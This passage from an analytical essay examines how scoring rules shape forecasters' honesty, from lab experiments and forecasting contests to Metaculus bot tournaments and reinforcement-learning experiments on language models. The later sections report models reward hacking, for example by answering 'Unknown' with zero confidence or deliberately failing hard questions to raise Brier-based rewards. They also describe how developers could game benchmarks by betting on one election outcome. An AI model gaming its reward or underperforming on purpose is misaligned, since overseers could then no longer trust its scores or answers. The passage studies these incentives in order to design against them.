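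Risk aversion can't explain all of the pull towards one half. Some questions were about the sum of the two dice, which made the probability harder to work out. For an 80% event of this kind, the fitted answer in the control group was 0.68, compared with 0.74 for an 80% event that was easier to work out, although the payments were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat a probability they find hard to calculate as if it were ambiguous.

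### When seeing the incentives makes answers worse

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, here $8, so that risk aversion shouldn't affect people's answers. They recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, aiming for about 60 per treatment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants were told the chance that it would pick red. They stated the probability that the urn was red, then revised it after each of two draws from the urn. The correct first answer in each round was the probability they had just been given.

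In the main treatment, Danz and colleagues told participants that honesty maximised their chance of winning and showed them how each possible answer would affect that chance. Another group didn't see these numbers. The group that saw them gave many more false answers, and the errors tended towards one half. A 2020 version of the study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation*, reports that error rates exceeded 40% when the incentives were shown and that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, later reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias.

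The numbers make a false answer look attractive. Suppose the urn is red with probability 0.8.

| Answer | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 appears to give up 5 points if the outcome is red to gain 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the change lowers the expected payment, but only by eight cents.

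A different proper rule wouldn't remove this temptation. Healy shows that requiring honesty to be best fixes the ratio of the gain to the loss. For a subject who is 80% sure the urn is red, a very small move in the report towards one half must gain four times as much if the urn is blue as it loses if the urn is red.

Three further treatments support the view that the displayed incentives caused the errors. In one, Danz and colleagues gave participants a calculator for the overall chance of winning. This removed the bias towards one half, but false answers remained common. In another, participants learned about the incentives only through feedback after each round. They began about as accurately as the group without the numbers, but their error rate rose until it matched that of the main treatment. In the third, participants had no prediction task and chose directly from the available pairs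 of winning chances. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament experiment, which compared men's and women's willingness to compete. Men entered the tournament more often than women, whether or not participants saw the incentives for the belief question. When participants did not see the incentives, their stated beliefs reproduced the original finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the gap in entry. When participants saw the incentives, the gender gap in confidence disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who entered.

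A proof that honesty is optimal doesn't guarantee honest answers from people who misread the payments or value them differently from the theory. People seem to answer more honestly when they are told that honesty is best but aren't shown a payment table. However, the first question in each round of the experiment by Danz and colleagues was unusually easy, because participants only had to repeat a number they had just seen. Their accuracy without the table doesn't show that the same instruction would motivate them to research a difficult question, though their revised answers followed similar patterns.

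Proper rules can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better answers than improper ones, and in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule outperformed the ordinary quadratic rule. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon ran an online comparison of the binarized rule, another method that in theory rewards honest answers, and simple unpaid questions. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages didn't always lead to better data.

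### Whether asking about beliefs changes the main task

Asking for a prediction can also change behaviour without any hedging, by making people think harder about the other players. The evidence that Blanco and colleagues review is mixed. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that people in a prisoner's dilemma defected more often after unpaid questions about their beliefs, but Wilcox and Feltovich couldn't replicate her findings. In a game where people could contribute to a shared fund, Gächter and Renner found that paid questions made a significant difference but unpaid ones didn't. In an experimental asset market, Haruvy and colleagues found that traders, who had money at stake, predicted prices about as accurately as observers who earned money only for their predictions.

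### Noticing a link and learning it from rewards

People in these experiments responded to links between payments when they noticed them, but they had little chance to discover a link by trial and error. Participants in Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma made each decision once, without feedback, and those in Danz and colleagues' study gave 30 answers each. By comparison, Turtel and colleagues' training run scored about 51,000 answers.

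For the urn with a 0.8 chance of red, answering honestly wins the prize only one percentage point more often than answering 0.7. Someone who saw only wins and losses would need to try each answer about 11,000 times for that difference to reach two standard errors. A learner that could compare the Brier scores of both answers on the same events would need only about 256 events. Training methods that sample several answers to each question make this kind of comparison, so they can respond to incentives far too small for a person to learn from experience.

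People's failure to exploit a link is therefore weak evidence that a trained model would also miss it, if exploiting it raised the expected reward. The distortions in these experiments may not carry over to models either. Danz and colleagues' participants became less accurate as they received more feedback, whereas training on the same expected payments would favour the honest answer. In the Copenhagen game, about a third of the people paid for both tasks chose the hedge. A model trained to maximise its expected payment would do best to choose X and confidently guess X only if it put the partner's chance of choosing X between 50% and 53%. This range would be the same under either payment scheme.

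## The record of forecasting contests and AI benchmarks

Entrants in a forecasting contest can study the rules for weeks, while people in a laboratory have little time to study how an experimenter will pay them. A few contest winners have described how they used those weeks.

### Two winners who played for the prize

In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won March Machine Learning Mania, a yearly contest on the data-science website Kaggle. Entrants give a win probability for every possible match in the US men's college basketball tournament. Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by Landgraf's employer, Battelle. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what the other entrants would submit, then simulated both 10,000 times to find the best submission. In an interview reproduced in the blog post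 *Wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that an honest entry would have had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, while the optimised submission, which used two entries, had a 25% chance.

Both figures come from Landgraf's own simulation. Part of the gain probably comes from the second entry, which can gamble on a different result, whereas a second honest entry would only repeat the first. Landgraf's model of the rivals was fairly accurate. More entrants had low losses in 2017 than it predicted, but the fifth-place loss was about what Landgraf expected. The optimised submission would still have missed the top five three times out of four, so winning the contest also took luck.

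Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341 in the 2015 edition, listed "Gamble more" among the lessons learned, by which Arfa meant changing the predictions for a few games by hand. Arfa added that most of the top teams had done this, and so had most of the bottom teams. The winner's loss was 0.439 and the median was 0.489. The log score was averaged over 63 games, so an entrant who called an even game with near-certainty and got it right lowered the average loss by 0.011. Four or five such lucky calls would cover the gap between the median and the winner.

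Interviewers rarely talk to the bottom teams, which makes gambling look both more common and more successful than it is. Suppose 20% of a group of equally skilled entrants gamble, and gambling raises the chance of a top-five finish from 15% to 25%. Gamblers would then account for 29% of the group's top-five finishes.

The other well-known account comes from the 2022 forecasting contest on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. The winner estimated the chance of winning by dividing the probability that a set of predictions would prove accurate by the number of competitors with similar predictions. Under this formula, a scenario with a 10% chance and two nearby rivals gives a better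 chance of winning (5%) than one with a 40% chance and twenty rivals (2%). The theory of winner-take-all contests predicts the same incentive to differ from rivals.

These two accounts establish that some capable people adjust their forecasts to improve their chance of winning the prize. They can't show how many entrants do this, or whether the strategy won either contest.

### What forecasting websites rewarded

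Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for such incentives in the rules of three forecasting websites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Some of the problems they found arise even when there is no prize.

Ranking people by their average Brier loss gives them a reason to skip hard questions. It also makes some answers certain to worsen their average. If a forecaster with an average loss of 0.09 gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the loss on that question will be above 0.09 whichever way it turns out.

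If the website instead adds up each forecaster's advantage over the others, forecasters gain by copying the average forecast on every question. Suppose two rivals answer 0.4 and 0.8, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject answers 0.6, their average. If the event happens, the newcomer's Brier loss is 0.16 and the rivals' average loss is 0.20. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.40, so the newcomer gains 0.04 either way. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that someone who copied the median forecast could reach the top 100 within a few months.

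Competition may also discourage people from sharing what they know. The ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered, with a range of 0.7% to 60%. One top-ten forecaster said that prizes had led to fewer comments. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows how much these forecasters would have commented without a ranking.

The clearest error was in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, which averaged each forecaster's Brier loss over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed early and its first days made up the whole average. Sempere and Lawsen take a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving no after a year. The first two weeks count fully if the answer is yes, but for only 2/52 of the score if it is no. This breaks condition 3, and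 the best answer during those two weeks is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 2/52) = 0.74.

The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and used a proper scoring rule on its internal platform. It had raised the issue during the US government forecasting programme that made its method famous, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that some of the programme's findings about the benefits of pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 depend on the faulty rule, though they expect the effect to be small.

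Forecasters can weight outcomes unequally even when the website does not. A forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell commented that a question would bring many points if it resolved yes, but could resolve no only about five years later, when the points would probably no longer matter. If a point five years away is worth a tenth as much as one today, someone who thinks yes has a probability of 0.3 does best by answering 0.81.

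### Honest and extreme forecasters in simulation

Sempere and Lawsen also simulated contests that pay only the top entrants. In one, a perfect forecaster, who knows the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions, competes against 30 others for a place in the top three.

| Perfect forecaster's answers | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| Honest on all five questions | 13.5% |
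| Best distortion of one question | 16.2% |
| Best distortion of two questions | 17.3% |

A randomly chosen entrant would finish in the top three 9.7% of the time, so perfect knowledge helps surprisingly little over five questions. Each percentage has a standard error of about half a point, based on 5,000 simulations per setting. The gains from distortion therefore look real, although choosing the best of many distortions exaggerates them somewhat. Sempere and Lawsen found that the incentive to distort the forecast on any single question was much weaker after about ten questions.

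In a larger contest, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster finished in the top five about 10% of the time. Skilled forecasters who made five of their 30 forecasts too narrow finished there about 15% of the time. A group of unskilled forecasters, whose central guesses were off by up to 15 units on questions with a standard deviation of 10, also reached about 15%. Both groups finished in the top five more often than the perfect forecaster because their total scores varied more.

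Another simulation used ten yes-or-no questions. The entrants most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to even odds. Next came unskilled forecasters who got lucky, then skilled forecasters who slightly exaggerated all their forecasts, and finally honest skilled forecasters. On a question with even odds, a random extreme answer improves the Brier score by 0.25 half the time and worsens it by 0.75 the other half, compared with answering 50%. This makes the score much worse on average, but it can improve the chance of placing near the top when the field is small and most rivals are similar.

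These simulations show which strategies would work under assumed levels of skill, not what real entrants do. They also draw each question independently, so they omit the shared causes that make large gambles effective.

### How Metaculus divides its prize money

An older Metaculus contest on AI progress paid the top five forecasters in a round of about 30 questions according to their rank. Metaculus now usually pays according to points, using a formula that dates from March 2024 and is described in its *Scores FAQ*. On each question, a forecaster receives a Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of the other forecasters. Metaculus adds these up, giving lower weights to questions it considers highly correlated. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing, and the rest share the prize pool in proportion to the squares of their totals.

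Prize money rises faster than the total score. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions, five forecasters and a $1,000 prize pool. The best forecaster scores 40 points on every question, an equally good one joins halfway through, a third scores 10 points on every question, and the other two have negative totals.

| Total score | Prize if proportional to the total | Prize under the square |
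|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $571 | $762 |
| 600 | $286 | $190 |
| 300 | $143 | $48 |

Metaculus deliberately chose to base prizes on the square of a forecaster's total score. Sylvain writes in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the total spread the money so evenly that everyone received very little. When Metaculus applied the square to its past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the pool on average and the top ten received 73%. The previous formula, which had given the best forecaster 41%, used the exponential of the total, like the utility function of the risk-seeking answerer in the section on hedging. The incentive to gamble therefore did not weaken as a forecaster accumulated points. It does weaken under a square, because the curve becomes nearly straight over the range that one question can affect.

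How much this matters depends on the forecaster's points from other questions. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and all the rivals answer 0.5. The table gives the reported probability that maximises the expected square of the forecaster's total points, assuming the forecaster already knows their points from the other questions and the sum of the rivals' squared totals stays fixed.

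| Points from other questions | Best report on one question | Best report on ten questions with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.999 (the highest Metaculus allows) |

Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions, which is accurate for forecasters with large positive totals but not for those near zero. Suppose a forecaster has exactly zero points before the last question and agrees with every rival that the event has probability 0.8. Answering 0.8 earns nothing, while answering 0.999 gives an expected squared total of about 395 and answering 0.001 gives about 5,170. The forecaster does best by betting against their own belief, because being right alone earns far more points than being right with everyone else. A minimum prize of $50 strengthens this incentive because it makes small positive totals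 worthless.

The formula does better on condition 3. Metaculus sets question weights separately from the forecasts, and a question that resolves early scores zero for the rest of its planned duration. This removes the fault that Sempere and Lawsen found in Good Judgment Open, though it confuses users who get few points for being right. A skipped question also scores zero, which is what an average forecaster gets, so the total doesn't reward people for picking only easy questions. But the prize still depends on the sum of everyone's squared scores, which varies with the outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues warned against dividing a prize this way, although a single question changes the sum very little when there are many entrants.

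No formula can rule out outside stakes, such as the value of a high rank in itself. Sempere and Lawsen point out that when forecasters care about their reputation, even awarding the money by lottery won't stop them from trying to finish first. As for condition 5, paying more at the top gives good forecasters a reason to put in effort, which is why Metaculus used the square.

### Tournaments for bots

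Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots only, and most of the bots are built around language models. Its competition rules apply the standard prize formula unless a contest's page sets a different one. *FutureEval Spring Results*, from Metaculus, covers an early 2026 tournament with 173 bots, 297 scored questions and a $50,000 prize pool. Each question was open for 90 minutes, and only the forecast in place when it closed counted.

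The winning bot scored 5,442 points in total and the tenth scored 3,750. Squaring totals this large gives a bot almost no reason to distort a single answer, but it magnifies small differences. The winner's squared total is 2.1 times the tenth bot's. Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the top ten, whose average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 per question, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. Weaker bots have more reason to gamble, as do late entrants, who start with zero points.

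Some bot makers study the scoring closely. On questions about whole numbers that Metaculus had set up as continuous, they put all their probability on the integers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This inflated their scores compared with those of people, who have to draw a distribution by hand. Strictly speaking, the bots were being honest, since the outcome had to be a whole number, so the episode is not evidence of gambling. Metaculus responded by changing the question type.

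For its model leaderboard, Metaculus runs many language models with one simple, fixed prompt, and these bots can't win prizes, so developers have no reason to tune them for a place in the ranking. Luck still affects who comes first. In spring 2026, the best of 65 such bots averaged 11.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. If all 65 had been equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would have finished about 5 points above average.

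### Betting a benchmark on one election

Developers advertise the top position on a benchmark, and users tend to choose the models that hold it. Paleka and colleagues argue that this rewards the same gambles, even though a benchmark has no prize pool. They imagine a system that makes forecasts in September 2024 about events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in between. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under each possible winner and averages the two, but a forecaster that wants the top position should treat one winner as certain.

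If two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a policy has a 0.9 chance of being adopted under one and a 0.3 chance under the other, the honest forecast for the policy is 0.6.

| | Expected Brier loss, first candidate wins | Expected Brier loss, second candidate wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Answer that assumes the first candidate wins, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

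If the first candidate wins, the gambler's loss over hundreds of similar questions is half the honest forecaster's. Paleka and colleagues' own toy example works like the hidden-event contest described earlier, with coin flips as the questions and one rival betting each way. With 100 flips, the honest forecaster would have the best log score only about 4% of the time. They add that a gambler might pick the candidate whose victory would make later events easier to predict, rather than the more likely winner.

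If a benchmark compares many models with different biases, even unintended ones, some will lean towards the candidate who wins an election, and the top model's score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse.

In 2025 they considered it unclear whether language models bet in this way, because models were not very consistent from one question to the next. A model that assumes one winner on the loan question and the other on a tariff question gains little from either assumption. This doubt is reasonable for models that haven't been prompted to assume a winner, but a developer could fix the inconsistency by adding one line to the prompt stating who won.

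The scoring rule also affects which questions developers have reason to work on. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark with 50 questions that have even odds and 50 about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A model that predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the even-odds questions has an average Brier loss of 0.125. A model that gives each rare event a 5% chance but cuts its loss on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages 0.099 and ranks higher. Developers can therefore improve their ranking more by working on the even-odds questions, even if the rare events, such as wars or large earthquakes, are the ones that matter.

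### Error bars when questions share a cause

Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem if their outcomes share the same causes. ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, had 6,402 in the count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. About half of them (3,220) came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates, both asking whether the number of events of some type in a country would exceed its recent average. These questions probably provide less independent information than their number suggests.

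In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, Metaculus called correlated questions an "unsolved and thorny problem" and proposed giving them less weight in both the scores and the significance tests. In spring 2026, removing the weights kept the same bots in the top ten and only swapped the eighth and tenth. That result is reassuring, but the weights can only correct for groups of questions that somebody recognises as related.

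A weak correlation across all the questions is much harder to notice. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of ten bots by an average of 1.25 points per question on 99 questions that Metaculus weighted equally, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.9. If the score differences had an average correlation of 0.02 between questions, the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant anyway, but in another season an error of this size could make a real tie look like a victory.

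Paleka and colleagues borrow two remedies from finance. One is to adjust scores for risk, as investors do when they compare a fund's average return with how much its returns vary. Metaculus did something similar in its analysis of a bot tournament in late 2024, when it sorted bots by the lower end of their confidence intervals, which penalises erratic scores. But the variation within one tournament can't reveal that a forecaster bet on an election, because if the bet succeeds, the forecaster does well on nearly every question and may look steady as well as accurate.

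The other remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. A forecaster that bets on one 50-50 event in each of three periods has only a one in eight chance of being right every time. Paleka and colleagues stress that the date of the forecasts has to change too. Otherwise, questions that resolve in different months may all depend on the same election. Changing the date is difficult with past events, because the time between the end of a model's training data and the present keeps shrinking. Live contests don't have that problem. Metaculus holds three main bot tournaments a year, along with two-week contests of about 60 questions each. A bot that stays near the top for several seasons provides better evidence of skill than one that wins once.

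Researchers could also test directly whether a model is betting on one election result. They could ask it for the probability of the loan policy, the probability of the policy under each possible winner, and each candidate's chance of winning. A model that answers 0.9 and 0.3 for the two winners and gives each candidate a 0.5 chance should answer 0.6 for the policy. If it answers 0.9, and leans towards the same winner on hundreds of other questions, it is treating the election as settled. Researchers could run this test before anyone knew the result, so it would detect models that bet on the loser as well as those that bet on the winner.

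## Training experiments on language models

In a training experiment, researchers can take one model, change only the reward and compare the results, whereas a contest doesn't show what the entrants would have answered under different rules. Most of these experiments link only two questions: what the answer to a problem is, and how likely that answer is to be right.

### Answers and confidence trained together

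Tan and colleagues ran the widest comparison, training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model, with thirteen reward schemes on four sets of questions. Two of the sets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. The third, HotpotQA, supplies several passages with each question, and the answer depends on combining facts from them. For the fourth, they removed two passages at random from each HotpotQA question, which made some questions much harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

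| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63 | 43 | 21 | 39 | 32 | 66 |
| Brier score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 65 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 65 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63 | 42 | 20 | 38 | 31 | 65 |
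| Correctness plus 0.19 times the log score | 63 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 | 65 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61 | 40 | 19 | 23 | 32 | 64 |

When the reward covered only the confidence, the model stopped solving problems. Late in training, models that exploited their reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is the best policy when the Brier score is the only reward.

The double Brier penalty had a more selective effect on the modified HotpotQA questions. In theory, it rewards the model for deliberately failing any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. The model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions, nearly half on medium ones and more than half on hard ones. Some loss on easy questions also fits the theory, because the model's chance of success can average 63% across them and still be below 50% on many.

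On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero, which goes further than the theory predicts. The model trained for correctness solved 53% of the easy DeepMath problems, so it must have had a better than even chance on some of them. Under the double penalty, an honest attempt with an 80% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.48 and a deliberate failure earns 0, so the model lost reward it could have earned by trying. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model samples. If "Unknown" spreads from the hard problems to the rest, the model produces no real attempts to reinforce. The questions then affect one another through the model's shared parameters, even though the grader scores each one separately.

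The double penalty did no visible damage on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. This is surprising for the hard BigMath problems, since the model solves only 32% of them. Perhaps the model kept attempting them because attempts are rewarded on most of BigMath, where it solves 95% of the easy problems and 75% of the medium ones. Or its chance of solving most hard problems may be close to zero, in which case failing on purpose gains little. An honest attempt with a 5% chance of success has an expected score only 0.045 lower than giving up. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

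The schemes that are safe in theory mostly kept their accuracy, but the Brier-log hybrid scored 23% on medium DeepMath problems instead of 39%. Hacking is an unlikely cause, because the hybrid never rewards deliberate failure. But it gives little reward for a real attempt when success is unlikely. With a 0.4 chance of success and an honest confidence, the average reward for an attempt is 0.09 under the hybrid, 0.16 under the single Brier penalty and 0.40 under correctness alone. The hybrid's incentive is in the right direction but may be too weak to teach a small model difficult mathematics.

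Damani and colleagues also found that the single Brier penalty barely changes accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with zero, one or both of the relevant passages missing. The model answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly when trained with the combined reward, and 63.0% when rewarded for correctness alone. The combined reward reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with the combined reward and 72.9% with correctness alone, and the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

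The log score was tested in two settings. One is a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and has to predict the next draw. It can also answer −1, which is never right. When trained on correctness plus a Brier score, the model predicted 34% of the draws correctly. When trained on correctness plus a log score, it answered −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time and got none right.

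On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score still answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of hacking. However, their test questions included both relevant passages, so a model that had learned to fail only when a passage was missing would look normal. Tan and colleagues' smaller model lost two thirds of its correct answers even on easy questions under a similar reward, so the result probably also depends on the model or the details of training.

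### A result that seems to contradict the proof

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, used the single Brier penalty and got a much worse result. They trained three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They tested each model on three question sets, and in eight of the nine comparisons accuracy was lower than under a reward for correctness and format alone. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 43% to 22% on one set, and the largest model's fell from 41% to 24% on another. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking.

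Damani and colleagues proved that this reward gives no reason to fail for a model that states honest confidences. The published figures suggest that these models didn't. On HotpotQA, the smallest model had a Brier loss of 0.148 and a calibration error of 0.148. The two numbers were also nearly equal in the other eight tests. This pattern appears when almost every stated confidence is 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues' model used the whole range, and its Brier loss of 0.21 was far above its calibration error of 0.03.

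If a model states a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0, so the reward gives the model no incentive to get that question right. A model that states zero confidence on every question it finds difficult can therefore lose accuracy under a reward that would not harm the accuracy of a model that reports its confidence honestly.

This would also explain why a smaller penalty helped. With the Brier score weighted by a third, a right answer with zero confidence still earns two thirds of a point more than a wrong one. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original reward in eight of the nine tests and was 6.6 points higher in the other. Xuan and colleagues also propose a new reward, which pays

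1 + β₁ · [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer and −β₂ · q² for a wrong one,

where q is the confidence. A right answer always earns at least one point more than a wrong one. Accuracy under this reward was never more than 0.7 points below the original and was higher in six of the nine tests.

If β₁ and β₂ both equal one half, the two remedies differ only in scale, because the new reward is exactly 1.5 times the one with a third of the Brier score. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the confidence score has a different weight for right answers than for wrong ones, which breaks condition 3 and moves the best report away from the true chance of success.

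The extreme confidences could have come from the starting models. Before any training on confidence, the smallest search model stated an average confidence of 0.97 on a set of HotpotQA questions that it got wrong. The training algorithm could also have caused them. Xuan and colleagues used GRPO, whose standard form divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. This division can by itself push honest probabilities towards 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left it out.

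### What GRPO does to a proper score

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the model's four sampled forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The last two columns average over whether the event happens.

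| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average result after subtracting the mean | Average result after dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

The honest forecast still gets the best result after the program subtracts the mean. Bereket and Leskovec show that the subtraction only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of sampled answers, because each answer contributes to the mean subtracted from it. With four answers, the expected update is three quarters as large and points in the same direction.

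The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by these standard deviations breaks condition 3, because it gives the first case about three times the weight of the second. After the division, 0.9 has the best result of the four reports, and the first section's formula for weighted outcomes gives a best report of 0.87.

The distortion feeds on itself. If the sampled forecasts lie close to some value r, then for any smooth proper rule the scores' spread is proportional to 1 − r when the event happens and to r when it doesn't. The best report under the divided scores is therefore given by

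logit(best report) = logit(p) + logit(r).

If a model starts with an honest report of 0.7, its best report is 0.84. If it moves to 0.84, its best report becomes 0.93, and after another move, 0.97. The report stops moving only at 0 or 1, unless the event has exactly even odds.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they estimated GRPO's updates numerically for an event with probability 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores did little harm, because the scores then vary equally whether or not the event happens. The bias appeared once the forecasts clustered around the true probability, and it grew as they moved higher. Training can therefore seem to go well at first. In their gene experiment, the reward on held-out questions began to fall early in the GRPO run.

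They also ruled out another possible cause, a rule GRPO borrows from an older training method, PPO, that limits how far a single update can change the model. Tightening this limit by a factor of 200 made almost no difference in their toy problem. PPO and a third method, RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts in both experiments. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other sampled answers, but neither divides by the spread of the rewards.

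The bias also removes information about which events are more likely. If a model answers 0.99 for two events with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, its forecasts can't be used to rank them. When one event that happened and one that didn't were picked at random from the toy problem, the event that happened had the higher forecast 75% of the time with the division and 82% of the time without it.

When each question has one fixed right answer and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the division can't create this bias, but it does change how much each question matters. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. A small improvement in the chance of success therefore counts about five times as much on a question of the second kind. The weights then depend on the model's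 own answers, which also breaks condition 3, although the best answer to each question stays the same.

### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes in *ALPHABET*. In their result for large groups, the division replaces each outcome's true probability with that probability divided by the spread of the outcome's scores, and rescales the results to add to one. Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spreads are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The training target is then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which makes the second candidate the favourite. With several outcomes, the division can not only exaggerate a forecast but also flatten it or move probability between outcomes.

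The experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches dated news articles before forecasting. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward and another used the log score. Within each pair, the runs differed only in whether they included the division. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse on new questions, though the model picked the right outcome about as often with it as without it. Most of the damage was to calibration. The forecasts became too extreme, although the theory also allows other distortions.

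This result matches Bereket and Leskovec's, but comes from a much larger model and a different kind of question. It also means extreme forecasts from a GRPO-trained model are weak evidence of gambling or hedging. Before looking for a strategy, a researcher should check whether the training program divided by the spread of the rewards.

### One outcome, many training questions

A sum of proper scores rewards honest forecasts even when outcomes are correlated, but only on average over all the outcomes that were possible, and a training set contains only the ones that occurred. In the earlier example of a policy that depended on an election, the honest forecast before the vote was 0.6. If the first candidate won, the outcomes of all the training questions about such policies reflect that victory, and answering 0.9 has half the average Brier loss of answering 0.6. Training on hundreds of these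 questions therefore rewards the model for assuming the actual winner, even though neither the model nor the developer is betting on anything.

One resolved question can also reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues describe a training set in which a question about who will win an election comes before one about who will win the primaries. Once training has rewarded the model for naming the election's winner, it can infer that the same candidate won their party's primary and score well on the second question without forecasting. A proper score doesn't discourage this, because a near-certain answer has the best expected score when the result can be inferred. The danger is that the model learns to be just as certain about events that haven't happened yet.

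Sorting the questions by date reduces the problem, but Paleka and colleagues argue that it still doesn't reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead. For example, a question asked in January might be about an election in November. If the developer sorts by the date of asking, the model learns the election result before it sees a February question about the primaries. If the developer sorts by outcome date, the model reaches the January question after learning what happened from February to October. Either way, the training set contains fewer real long-range forecasts than its dates suggest.

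Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site, with the Brier score as the reward. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, and report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting because the model had in effect learned the future. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. All 1,265 test forecasts started after the last training question had resolved. This keeps training outcomes from revealing the test answers, but one training question can still reveal the answer to another.

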